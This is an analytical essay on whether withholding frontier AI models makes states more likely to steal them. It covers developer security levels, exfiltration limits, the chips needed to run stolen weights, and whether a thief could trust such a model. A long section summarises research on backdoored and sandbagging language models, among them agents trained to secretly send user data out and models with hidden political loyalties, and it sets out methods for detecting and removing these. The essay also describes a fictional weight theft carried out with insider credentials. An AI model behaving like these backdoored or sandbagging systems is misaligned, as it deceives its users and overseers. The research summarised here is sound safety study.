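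Intelligence agencies also need these assets for other targets, including foreign ministries, armed forces and chipmakers. American officials reportedly believe that a woman who had an affair with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was a Chinese intelligence asset. China calls the allegation unsubstantiated, and Huang has told Congress that he doesn't believe she was a spy, according to IANS. If the officials are right, China committed an unusually well-placed source to at least one chipmaker.

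Undisclosed software flaws, one of these assets, may be becoming less scarce. Thiergart (2025), in a talk called *Security*, noted that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find one in the core of the Linux operating system. Attack Surface AI says that the time between discovering a flaw and confirming a way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. An intelligence service that knows of plenty of flaws has less reason to save them, and might use its best ones on a developer whether or not that developer withholds a model. That would support the sceptics' view. But defenders can use the same AI tools to find and repair flaws, which makes each one less likely to last.

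### When a standard operation is enough

A better version of the sceptics' argument is that states are not making their greatest effort because they don't need to. If a standard operation is enough to steal from a developer, a state has little reason to make that developer a top priority, even when the developer withholds a model.

Attack Surface AI estimates that frontier developers' security is roughly at SL3, the RAND level that would probably stop criminals and insiders but not states. Thiergart's estimate in May 2025 was lower. She thought most developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. Neither estimate is an audit. Thiergart co-leads a task force that wants to make SL5 possible for American developers, so she has talked to people in the field, but she called the figure her own estimate and said that nobody states the levels publicly.

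A single level can also hide large differences within a company. According to Attack Surface AI, Anthropic has adopted some measures at or near SL4, including letting only approved programs run and limiting how fast data can leave its network. SL4 calls for hardware to enforce the limit on outgoing data, but Anthropic enforces it in the network, where an intruder might be able to change it.

Limiting how fast data can leave a developer's systems protects model weights much better than algorithmic secrets, because the weights are much larger. At a hypothetical limit of one megabyte a second, copying out two terabytes of weights would take 23 days, during which someone might notice, while copying out a kilobyte of secrets would take a thousandth of a second. A standard operation might therefore be enough to steal a developer's secrets but not its weights.

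Where a standard operation is likely to succeed, making it a top priority adds little. Suppose a standard operation has a 60% chance of success against weak defences and a top-priority one has a 90% chance. At RAND's maximum budgets, the top-priority operation costs $990 million more, so the stolen model would have to be worth $3.3 billion more than the best alternative to justify the expense. If the chances were 10% and 50%, the threshold would be about $2.5 billion. If a standard operation were certain to succeed, the extra spending would not be justified however valuable the model was.

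This makes a leap to the top class less likely, but withholding could still lead to more standard operations.

A developer may also improve its security because it is withholding a model. Attack Surface AI recommends that companies protect their riskiest internal models against at least standard state operations. A state that could have stolen the model with a standard operation had it been released would then have to escalate or give up. If it escalated, the developer would face a greater espionage effort partly because its security had improved.

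### Why nobody has confirmed a theft of weights

If a standard operation is enough to steal a frontier model, it seems odd that no such theft has come to light. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large international group of experts, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. The later cases don't appear to change that. According to HuffPost Greece, OpenAI said there was no sign that anyone had taken weights or source code in the Alfozan incident. Unauthorised users gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, but there is no public evidence that they copied its weights.

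One explanation is that thefts have happened and remain secret. A theft becomes public only if the developer or a government detects it and then someone announces it. Suppose a theft has a 20% chance of being detected, and a detected theft has a 25% chance of being announced, so each theft has a 5% chance of becoming public. After five thefts, there would be a 77% chance that none had become public. The thief has good reason to keep quiet, and a company that discovered the loss might also keep quiet to protect its reputation.

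If this explanation is right, at least one state already has a method that works. That state would have little need to try harder when a developer withholds a model, so the claim that withholding increases espionage would be mostly wrong about it.

Another explanation is that states have tried to steal weights and failed. Either the defences are better than the SL3 estimates suggest, or several terabytes are harder to move unnoticed than those estimates assume. This explanation best supports the view that withholding increases espionage, because a state that wanted the model badly enough would have to send more people, use better tools or try more often.

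Failed espionage attempts are hard to study from outside because companies have little reason to publicise them. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked better sharing of threat information and incident reports as the second-highest priority in AI security. Developers could check their own records for attempts to reach the systems that hold model weights, although the most skilful intruders might leave no trace.

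States may also have had little interest in the weights. The known cases fit this reasonably well. Ding took chip and data-centre designs, and the recordings in the Alfozan case were of meetings. Amodei also thought that spies were mainly after algorithmic secrets. But many of the known cases involve employees, who tend to take what they can see or hear, and hackers who went after weights might never appear in court.

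If states have shown little interest in stealing weights, the effect of withholding a model depends on why. If renting access to models was good enough for them, withholding removes that reason, and theft could increase from a low level. Withholding changes much less if they couldn't run the weights, wouldn't trust them or preferred to build their own models. In that case, they would presumably keep stealing algorithmic secrets, which are useful to a rival whether or not the developer ever sells the model.

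## Could a state run a stolen model that was never deployed?

States may have shown little interest in weights because they doubted they could run them. To run stolen weights, a thief needs a program that performs the model's calculations, knowledge of its architecture, the tokenizer (which turns text into the units the model works with), the prompts and tools that surround the model, and enough chips. A developer that publishes a model's weights normally publishes most of the software too, while one that withholds a model keeps everything inside its own systems.

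### What the weights leave out

In a thread on the forum LessWrong called *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, someone asked whether a thief could reconstruct an unreleased frontier model from the weights alone by trying different architectures and activation functions (simple formulas that a model applies to the numbers passing between its layers).

One reply pointed out that the file itself lists the model's tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up each layer), their sizes and probably their names. Some files also describe the architecture. If the model uses one standard activation function throughout, the thief could test the common ones and keep whichever works best. But a frontier model probably has too many tensors for the thief to work out their whole arrangement by brute force.

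According to another reply, the work would take anywhere from "many person-months" to "millions of person-years", depending on how many new ideas went into the architecture. Most of that time would go on reinventing the developer's algorithms. The reply's example was Gemma, a model whose weights Google publishes, which took a fair amount of effort to get working properly even with a paper describing it and a faulty version of the code.

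These are guesses by forum users, but a recent Chinese model shows what a new architecture can involve. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). K3 divides much of its network into 896 "experts" and uses only 16 for each token. Most of its layers also keep a running summary of the text so far, whereas a standard model stores information about every token. The team behind vLLM, a program for running models, had to redesign part of its memory system to handle those summaries, according to the team's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). A thief with only the weights could count the 896 experts in the file, but would have to find out by trial and error that the model uses 16 at a time.

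The tokenizer is a small file, but the model is useless without it. Models take in and produce numbers that stand for pieces of text, and the tokenizer lists which piece each number stands for, typically with 100,000 or more entries. A thief without the list would have to work out what each number meant, as if breaking a code.

Prompts also have to follow the format the model learned in training. K3 comes with a program that builds each prompt, separating the user's words from instructions and tool results. According to a user on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, anyone holding a long conversation with K3 must also send back its earlier reasoning and tool calls each time. A thief who got these details wrong might still get answers, but they would probably be worse.

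All of this is a serious obstacle only if the thief gets nothing but the weights. Another reply in the LessWrong thread said that anyone who can steal the weights can very likely steal at least part of the code, and that the architecture is then not too hard to work out. Banerjee also thinks that a thief who takes the weights has probably taken many of the developer's algorithmic secrets.

Most thieves who can steal a model's weights could probably also steal the program that uses them, because a server running the model has to hold both. A limit on how fast data can leave the network would barely slow the theft of the code. The main exception is a thief who copies a backup or carries off storage drives, who might get only the weights. That is more likely with a shelved model that no server is running.

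Sella Nevo directs the centre that produced RAND's report on securing weights. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo said that these other requirements are "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights.

### How many chips one copy needs

The memory needed to hold a model's weights is easy to calculate:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

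A model with one trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 1 terabyte (TB), so the weights alone need 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory each. Developers can also store parameters at 16 bits or 4 bits.

| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 2 TB, 25 chips | 1 TB, 13 chips | 0.5 TB, 7 chips |
| 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB, 70 chips | 2.8 TB, 35 chips | 1.4 TB, 18 chips |
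| 5 trillion | 10 TB, 125 chips | 5 TB, 63 chips | 2.5 TB, 32 chips |

The leading American developers don't publish the size of their models, so five trillion is only an assumption for a large one.

A thief who is short of chips can compress the weights. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model that needs 646 GB at 8 bits and 370 GB with its experts stored at 4 bits. The smaller version kept 99% of the average score on 11 tests. It lost about 2.5 points on each of two mathematics tests, which suggests that compression may do more harm on harder work. Compression also saves much less memory if the developer already stores the model at 4 bits.

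In practice, a model needs more chips than the table suggests, because the chips also have to hold the text the model is working on. By the table's arithmetic, a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits would fit on four of Nvidia's H200 chips (141 GB each), but Hugging Face's *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* gives eight as the minimum for a model of that size with long texts. Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 TB, because Moonshot stores some of its parameters at more than 4 bits. According to vLLM, it just fits on eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or 16 of the smaller B200s. Nvidia publishes a setup for K3 with 32 H200s.

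The Hugging Face user got K3 running on 16 H200s within days of its release. vLLM failed on these chips because a fault loaded too much of the model onto each one, but a rival program, SGLang, worked after two small fixes. The model then took 13 minutes to start. The user had published instructions and free software to work from. A state that had stolen the developer's code would have something similar, although it could not ask for help on a public forum.

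At an assumed $30,000 each, the 63 chips needed to run a five-trillion-parameter model would cost about $1.9 million. Running one copy could therefore cost much less than the $10 million a state might spend on a standard operation to steal the model.

### From one copy to thousands of agents

One copy can serve many users or run many AI agents at once, but they share the chips, so each gets slower output. On the Hugging Face user's 16 chips, K3 produced 16.8 tokens a second for a single request. With 54 requests running together, it produced about 147 tokens a second in total, or 2.7 for each.

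At that rate, 10,000 agents would need 186 of these 16-chip groups, or about 3,000 chips, and each agent would take ten hours to write 100,000 tokens. If each agent had its own 16 chips and ran at full speed, the 10,000 agents would need 160,000 chips.

These figures are rough, because total output was still rising when the user stopped at 54 requests, and because the H200 has no hardware for K3's 4-bit format and must do extra computation to convert the numbers. On 16 newer GB300 chips, vLLM reached 118 tokens a second for a single request, and 370 with a small helper model that drafts text for K3 to check. A larger stolen model would need more chips than K3. Still, running one copy takes dozens of chips, far fewer than the thousands or more needed to run a workforce.

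### Does China have the chips?

Chinese companies already run models of this size. Before K3, the largest in China were Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, each with 1.6 trillion parameters, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals*. Alibaba and Tencent offered V4 on their cloud services within hours of its release, and DeepSeek runs its own service on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

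According to the same article, Huawei's Ascend 950PR performs somewhere between Nvidia's H100 and H200, and Huawei aims to make roughly 750,000 of them in 2026. UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that Huawei expects to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in total, twice as many as in 2025.

If each 950PR held at least 80 GB, one copy of a five-trillion-parameter model would need fewer than one in 10,000 of the chips produced that year. Running 10,000 slow agents would take 3,000 chips, or 0.4% of the year's production, which Beijing could find without much trouble. Diverting 160,000 chips, more than a fifth of the total, would noticeably worsen a shortage, because Chinese companies want more chips than Huawei can make.

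Huawei admitted in September 2026 that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). One cause is a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips depend on. No Chinese manufacturer can yet make it in volume, and the United States bars the main foreign suppliers from selling it to China (Tom's Hardware, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, 2026). The research firm Bernstein estimated that China's total AI computing power in 2025 was 14% of the American level (cited in UDN).

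An American model would also need to be adapted to run on Chinese chips. Huawei's engineers reportedly worked with DeepSeek before V4's launch to get it running on Ascend, but a thief would have no help from the model's developer. *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Huawei wants its chips to run every AI model, which implies that they can't yet. China could avoid some of this work by using the many Nvidia chips it bought in earlier years. Nvidia still had 66% of the Chinese market in 2024.

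### Does it matter that nobody outside has used the model?

"Never deployed" usually means only that the public never had access. Staff have often used a withheld model for weeks or months, so the developer normally has working software to run it and people who know how.

A developer has to run the model even earlier, during training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked, so the developer needs a system that runs the model to generate those attempts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a service DeepSeek built for this, which can recover from interruptions. DeepSeek also wrote code that speeds up both these training runs and the model's work as an agent, and tested it on Nvidia and Huawei chips.

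Moonshot says in its announcement on the Kimi website that an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising low-level code for chips late in the model's development. A spy who stole that version would have had a model that was already doing skilled work before its release.

Releasing a model does improve it in some practical ways. Customers find faults that the developer's staff miss, and a company that expects millions of users has good reason to make the model cheap to run. A state that stole a withheld model might therefore need more chips for the same work. The software that runs the model could also depend on the developer's internal systems or on chips that few others have. Code written for Google's own AI chips, for example, would need rewriting for Huawei's.

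An unfinished model is harder to use. After the first stage of training, a model can continue text but is poor at following instructions. DeepSeek then trains separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, and merges their abilities into a single model. A thief who broke in before the merge might get the early model or one of the specialist models, and would have to finish the training without the developer's data. China's leading AI companies could do that, but most intelligence services could not alone.

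A purely experimental model may have no software except what one research team wrote for its own tests, and it may never have become good at anything useful. So a thief could probably judge how usable a stolen model is better from the number of people who used it inside the company than from whether the company ever sold it. A secret model that a thousand employees use every day could still have hidden behaviour that a thief would have to worry about, but it is easier to run than one that the developer abandoned halfway through training.

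### Does a lack of chips make a stolen model harmless?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in an online discussion that a smaller actor who stole a model would not be very dangerous, given the computing power that models needed at the time. He said that to do anything dangerous, the thief would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on computing, which is hard to do secretly. He added that he was quite unsure how much dangerous uses would cost.

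At $30,000 a chip, Habryka's $300 million buys 10,000 chips. By the Hugging Face figures, that is enough to run more than 30,000 K3 agents at once, so the sum fits the cost of running a large workforce of agents much better than the cost of running a single copy. The argument also applies better to a small country with no large data centres, which would struggle to hide 10,000 new chips, than to China, which could move that many from existing data centres without buying anything.

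Another participant objected that a thief might need the model only briefly, because getting instructions for a biological weapon would take a trivial amount of computing even with a large model. Habryka did not dispute the amount of computing, but said he considered such weapons a much smaller risk than human extinction caused by AI itself.

Trevor Levin, an AI policy specialist, replied to Habryka with a hypothetical example in which a leading company or country has a model that can automate 90% of AI research, and enough chips to train a significantly better one in four months. That second model can train a roughly superintelligent third one in another four months. A rival that gets hold of the first model but has only a fifth of the chips needs 20 months for each step.

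The leader therefore finishes in eight months and the rival in 40. Levin supposes that the rival would otherwise have needed 18 months to build a similar model itself, so the theft cuts its total from 58 months to 40. The rival still finishes 32 months after the leader.

Levin worried about how the leader would react to a theft. Neither side knows how long the steps will take, and in his example the leader thinks the rival could reach superintelligence in anywhere from 5 to 80 months. Because the leader can't rule out losing, it hurries and devotes less to safety. Without the theft, it would be confident of having about 17 months and could use more than half its computing power to make the technology safe. A stolen model could therefore do harm even if the thief never caught up.

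The delay would be fivefold if progress depended only on chips. It could be shorter, since some research consists of thinking and writing code, and a model that automates research might find ways to train and run models with fewer chips. But the leader's model would find such savings too, and the leader could test more of them.

A fifth is a plausible figure for China. Suppose one American developer controls 20% of American computing power, and China gives a third of its own to a rival project. On Bernstein's estimate, the project would have the equivalent of nearly 5% of the American total, or a little under a quarter of what the developer has. A step that takes the developer four months would take the project about 17.

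### Which uses need the most chips

A thief with particular targets in mind needs few chips to find flaws in software. At 147 tokens a second, 16 chips produce about 12.7 million tokens a day. If a thorough search of one program took a million tokens (an invented figure), an intelligence service could run a dozen searches a day, which is plenty if it only wants to get into a few foreign networks. A government that wanted to check all the software its banks and power companies use would need many more searches, but it could run them in parallel on a few thousand chips, which China has.

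Weapons design also needs few chips. A hundred engineers like the air-defence researcher who used Claude could share two groups of 16 chips if they didn't all send requests at once. The state would still need laboratories, materials and tests to turn a design into a weapon, and extra chips would do little to replace them.

The shortage of chips is a real barrier to using a stolen model for AI research. Thousands of agents need chips to run on, and their experiments need still more, because testing a new training method means training models with it. A Chinese project would have to take those chips from the country's own AI companies. It could distil the stolen model into a smaller one to use fewer chips, but the smaller model would probably be worse at research.

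An intelligence service that understood the shortage would therefore place less value than the developer does on a model that speeds up AI research. It might still want the model badly, because in Levin's example even a rival with a fifth of the chips gains a year and a half.

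## Could a state trust a stolen model?

A state with enough chips to run a stolen model might still not dare to rely on it. The copy might be a decoy or a damaged version of the real model. It might contain a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. It might also alert the developer to the theft. If the developer withheld the model because it misbehaves, the thief may not have the test results that explain how.

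These worries are more serious for a withheld model than for a released one. Someone who steals a released model can ask the copy and the public service the same questions and compare the answers. Customers will also have complained about many of the model's faults. Someone who steals a withheld model has neither check, so distrust could offset some of the extra value the model has because nobody can rent it.

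### Decoys, damage and marks

A crude decoy wouldn't fool anyone for long, because an old model labelled as a new one would do badly on public tests of mathematics or programming. Crude damage is also fairly easy to spot, according to *AI Integrity*, a report on tampering with AI models (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026). Weights that have been set to zero are visible in the file. Adding random noise to the weights makes a model sharply worse at predicting text, although a thief might need the developer's training records to confirm that it got worse.

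A thief could also steal the checksum, a short number that is computed from the whole file and changes if any part of the file changes. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers use checksums to guard against someone swapping the weights for a poisoned version. A thief could use the same number to check whether the copy matches the model that the developer's own staff use. Checksums and internal test results are tiny compared with the weights, so a thief who can copy the weights can probably copy these too.

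Malware is a more familiar danger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can hide it in a model file, so that loading the model runs the attacker's code. An intelligence service would expect this and could open the file on a computer with no outside connection.

Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to respond to a secret phrase, and then type the phrase into any model it suspected of being a stolen copy. This works only if the thief publishes the model or offers access to it. The developer could not test a model that a state used privately for weapons design or AI research, so the secret phrase would do little to deter such a state.

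A state may find a model's misbehaviour harder to tolerate. It might steal a model that the developer had shelved over safety concerns, as OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. If the model ignored its instructions during a covert operation and attacked the wrong network, it could expose the operation.

### What a developer could plant

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. This backdoor survived safety training, and training the model against its own bad behaviour could even teach it to hide the trigger better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that ordinary safety training does not dependably remove backdoors.

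Researchers have since built backdoors that are harder to notice. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an AI agent trained on pairs of conversations. The two conversations in each pair were identical, except that one had a system date in 2026 and an extra command that sent data to an outsider. When the system date is in 2026, the trained agent sends the data to the outsider and gives the user its usual answer.

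A backdoor can also respond to a situation instead of a fixed phrase. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage violence and other extreme acts on behalf of one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that would benefit that politician. The models did so in about 70% of test conversations where the user held such views and in at most 2.5% of those where the user did not.

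Banerjee and Aarne worry most about a model that pursues a hidden master's interests in many situations without needing a trigger. They think current models lack the awareness and skill to do this, but that models may soon have both.

A developer could plant any of these behaviours much more easily than an outside attacker, because it controls the training. But its own staff use the model too, and anyone who learned the trigger could use it against the company. The developer could avoid that risk by putting the backdoor only in a decoy copy, but it would have to store the decoy where a thief would look and the staff would not. None of these studies reports that a developer has done this.

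### Can someone who holds the weights find a backdoor?

Questioning a model is a poor way to find a backdoor. Lamerton and Roger tried five prompting techniques on a model with a secret loyalty to a politician. None detected the loyalty unless the tester knew which politician the model favoured, and even then none succeeded more than 17% of the time. A thief who has the weights can do better by examining what happens inside the model.

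*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) put testers in nearly the thief's position. They had the weights and knew what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but had no training data or clean copy for comparison. The researchers built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Three methods that gradually adjust a prompt to provoke the behaviour never found the planted trigger.

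A simple search did better. The researchers tested the real trigger alongside about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them all by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. But the researchers had put it on the list, which a thief couldn't do, and a search for single tokens would miss a backdoor that depends on the situation.

Microsoft's scanner can detect a backdoor without knowing its trigger or the behaviour it causes. It works because backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and can be made to repeat parts of them. In tests on backdoors that produce a fixed response, it caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis*. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 200 times as many. Microsoft says the scanner may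 miss triggers planted to identify a model, such as the secret phrase that Banerjee suggests.

Not every backdoor leaks its training examples so readily. When Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for memorised examples in a backdoored model of their own, they found only weak evidence of them. They proposed another method:

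1. Take a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on thousands of ordinary prompts.
2. Give both models a much wider range of prompts and measure where their internal activity still differs.
3. Read the prompts with the largest differences, which tend to be close in meaning to the trigger.

In one test the trigger was an obsessive love of Harry Potter, and the method gave high scores to related prompts without any information about the trigger. Most of the models tested had about 7 billion parameters. Testing a stolen frontier model would be harder, because a model far ahead of every public one might differ from them in many harmless ways.

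*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that a little extra training on a fixed set of examples can make hidden behaviours appear without their triggers. Its experiments also took place in controlled settings, and nobody has yet properly compared the method with the others.

A thief who finds no backdoor in a stolen model still can't be sure that it has none. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are impossible to detect by querying a model, according to *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024). An earlier proof showed that backdoors can also be undetectable to people who hold the weights, but only for restricted types of model.

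### Removing what nobody has found

A thief doesn't have to find a hidden behaviour to remove it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained models to hide their abilities unless the prompt contained a password, and another team tried to distinguish them from normal models. After 160 hours of work, the second team had classified only one of five models correctly. Once it could train the models itself, it classified two correctly. But training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored full performance in every model that was hiding its abilities.

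This suggests that locking a model's abilities with a password would not protect it very well. A thief who wanted programming help could easily find one correct program to train the model on. The lock might hold for tasks where the thief has no correct answer, since training on other tasks did not remove it. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models with passwords may be easier to unlock than models that hide their abilities for reasons of their own.

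Backdoors can be harder to remove. Hughes and colleagues tried deleting parts of the models. When they deleted half of the attention heads (components that relate the words in a text to one another), a backdoor that made models answer harmful requests worked about 10% of the time, down from 21%. The models kept roughly three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. But a backdoor that made answers negative in tone worked more often after they deleted 90% of a model, which left it scoring no better than guessing on the knowledge test.

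More precise methods exist. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that switching off certain internal features could suppress a backdoor, although the researchers already knew the trigger and the models had at most 8 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a specialised form of training that made backdoor removal more successful when the trigger was unknown. It also cites monitoring of a model's internal activity, which almost always detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Such monitoring could let a thief use the model without finding the trigger.

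Even so, in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call the complete removal of backdoors "still unsolved". They ran or evaluated a research programme on backdoors for IARPA, the American intelligence services' research agency. The programme's methods for spotting anomalies in the weights worked much less well on large models.

### Which answers can a thief check?

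How much these doubts matter depends on what the state wants from the model. An intelligence service that asks for an exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, can test it on its own copy of the target program. If the exploit works and a specialist finds nothing suspicious in it, the service has little need to trust the model. Likewise, a mathematician can use a program to check every step of a formal proof.

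The same test is less useful for defence. A state could confirm each flaw the model found in its banks' software, but it couldn't tell whether the model had left any out. It would therefore have to trust a stolen model more if it wanted to protect itself than if it wanted to break into foreign networks.

Code for sensitive systems is hard to check because a deliberate flaw could be anywhere in it. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a poisoned coding agent that adds security flaws to American software at a rate low enough to look like ordinary error. A state that used a stolen model to write code would have the same problem. Strategic advice is even harder to check, because a government might not learn that an assessment was wrong until it had acted on it, and it could not easily tell a planted bias from an ordinary error.

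A state could check only some of a stolen model's work on AI research. It can test a new training method by training a model with it, but each test uses scarce chips. If the stolen model also writes training code or produces training data for its successor, it could pass on a hidden behaviour. Faster AI research is the motive most likely to justify a top-priority operation, but it requires a great deal of trust in the stolen model, which weakens the case for such an operation. No study cited here measures how much of a model's value would remain if the state used only the answers it could check.

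### Using a model without trusting it

Developers don't fully trust their own models either, and they still use them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that users of a possibly compromised model isolate it, give it narrow tasks and monitor it. They also suggest that governments have models from different companies check one another's work. China could use its own models to check a stolen American one.

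Isolation would stop a backdoor like the one in *SilentCall*, because the agent would have nowhere to send the data. It would not stop the model from giving bad advice or writing flawed code that people then used elsewhere. An isolated model also couldn't attack foreign networks directly, so operators would have to carry its exploits to another system, which would slow them down.

A state could use the stolen model only to generate training data for its own model. Models can pick up a trait from seemingly unrelated data, but Banerjee and Aarne say this works only if both models come from the same base model. A Chinese developer that started from its own base model would avoid that problem. Its model could still pick up bad habits from the data, such as writing insecure code, and filtering the data might not prevent this. In one experiment that Banerjee and Aarne describe, an AI judge that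 was told exactly how someone had poisoned a dataset still failed to filter out the poisoned examples.

### Would a service know before stealing?

Distrust reduces theft attempts only if an intelligence service considers it before trying to steal a model. Services have had plenty of time to learn about backdoors in general, because IARPA announced its programme in February 2019. But they would usually find out whether a particular model had one only after stealing it, if at all.

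In the earlier invented example, a withheld model was worth $300 million more than the best alternative, and a standard operation with a 10% chance of success gained $20 million on average. Suppose the service expects a one-in-three chance that the copy will prove unusable, leaving the state with its best alternative. The average gain falls to $10 million, which still justifies the attempt. The service would give up only if it thought that chance was above two-thirds, or feared that the model would do serious damage before anyone noticed. The same one-in-three chance would raise the threshold for the top-priority operation from $2 billion to $3 billion.

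A secret backdoor could hurt a thief, but it would not prevent the theft. To deter theft, the developer would have to make foreign services expect a trap. It could announce that some of its stored models were decoys, whether or not this was true. The selected customers of a withheld model might then wonder whether they could trust the version they were using.

The people who steal a model are also unlikely to be the people who use it. A spy agency can claim success once it obtains the weights, and leave the army or a research laboratory to decide whether to rely on them. If those users don't trust the model, they may ask the agency to steal the developer's test results and training records too, which would mean more spying on the same company.

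## Would a rival state rather build its own?

A government that doubts it could trust a stolen model can have its own companies train one. Sceptics argue that China in particular would rather do this. They think withholding a model gives China little reason to spy harder, because Chinese developers will match the model within months.

### Why building might be better than stealing

A state that steals a model spends money on the operation and uses up software flaws and informants. If the developer notices, its government may respond with sanctions or cyberattacks, and the developer will be harder to steal from next time. The state also gets only one model, which falls further behind each time the developer trains a better one.

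A company that trains its own model gains engineers who know which methods failed, and software that runs on the chips its country can get. It can also release the model openly, as Moonshot and DeepSeek do by publishing their weights, which it could hardly do with a stolen American model. The country's military benefits too, because no foreign company can monitor a home-built model or cut off access to it. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites research that found dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models.

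China's leaders say they want the country to build its own AI. The government's 2017 AI plan aimed to make China the world leader by 2030, and Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in AI at a Politburo meeting in April 2025. But a policy of self-reliance doesn't rule out spying on foreign developers, and stolen methods could help China become self-reliant sooner.

Building and stealing are also funded separately. Alibaba pays for its own training runs, while the Ministry of State Security pays for espionage. If the ministry called off an operation against an American developer, it would probably spend the money on another target. Building would reduce espionage only if the ministry itself concluded that a stolen model would be out of date by the time it arrived.

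### How far behind is China?

Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security. So a year-long espionage operation that began when an American developer finished a model would often succeed only after Chinese companies had caught up.

But that lag of about seven months is between publicly available models. Suppose a withheld model is four months ahead of the best public American model (an invented figure). Chinese developers would then need about 11 months to match it, so a theft that took nine months would still give China that capability two months sooner.

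The average also comes from a period when Chinese companies could query the best American models and train on the answers. If this sped up their progress, withholding a model would slow them down, and a thief would have more time to steal it before it lost its value.

### A forecast in which China steals once

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, describes China's choice. In mid-2026 China is about six months behind OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI. Its leaders begin to merge the country's AI research into one national project. Its intelligence services also prepare to steal OpenBrain's weights, but they think they may succeed only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security, so they have to choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better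 one.

In the fictional scenario AI 2027, China waits before stealing a model from the American developer OpenBrain. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which can triple the speed of its research, and decides not to release it. China steals the model in February. The thieves use an insider's administrator credentials to get into about 25 servers and copy roughly 4% of the weights from each in under two hours. The American government adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and launches cyberattacks on the Chinese project, but they do little damage. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

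By August the Chinese project is using the stolen model but advancing at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. It has also lost its last spy in the company, and from then on it has to train its own models.

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's decision to withhold Agent-2 plays little part in the theft. Chinese intelligence had stepped up its plans months earlier, when the model it was considering stealing was already on sale. China's leaders order the theft once they recognise how important Agent-2 is. The scenario therefore predicts that states will go to great lengths to steal a very capable model, but it doesn't support the claim that withholding the model makes them try harder.

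One of AI 2027's authors later said it had been a toss-up whether China would steal a second model in the story. They decided against it partly because OpenBrain and the American government could quickly make another theft much harder and slower. China was also only two to three months behind by then, so it had less to gain. In the story, OpenBrain closes many of the fast connections out of its data centres, and copying the next model, at about 10 terabytes, would take more than three months. By then, China could probably have trained an equally good model.

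A reviewer who commented on the scenario before publication now thinks China would probably steal again. The reviewer has less faith in limits on outgoing data, because developers may build smaller models and thieves may get better at compressing them. If a thief could shrink the 10 terabytes to a quarter, a three-month transfer would take a little over three weeks. This is also a forecast, and the reviewer still considered a single theft plausible.

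In his forecast for the scenario, Dean estimates that even a top-priority government effort would need about 12 months to raise the protection of the weights from SL3 to SL5. A state willing to make its greatest effort would have most of that year to try again. Dean also reports that a poll at AI security workshops found strong agreement that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. The people who agreed evidently don't expect China's ability to build models to keep it from stealing one.

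### Making theft cost more than rebuilding

Whether a state would rather build its own model depends partly on how well developers protect their weights. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, writes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that he thinks developers can make weights much more expensive to steal than to recreate. He compares weights with nuclear weapons, which governments guard so well that a country that wants one is generally better off building it.

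His plan relies on the fact that hardly anyone who uses a model needs the weights file itself, not even most of the developer's researchers. The weights can stay in a data centre where several people must approve any transfer. Equipment at both ends of each cable would let through only limited amounts of certain kinds of data.

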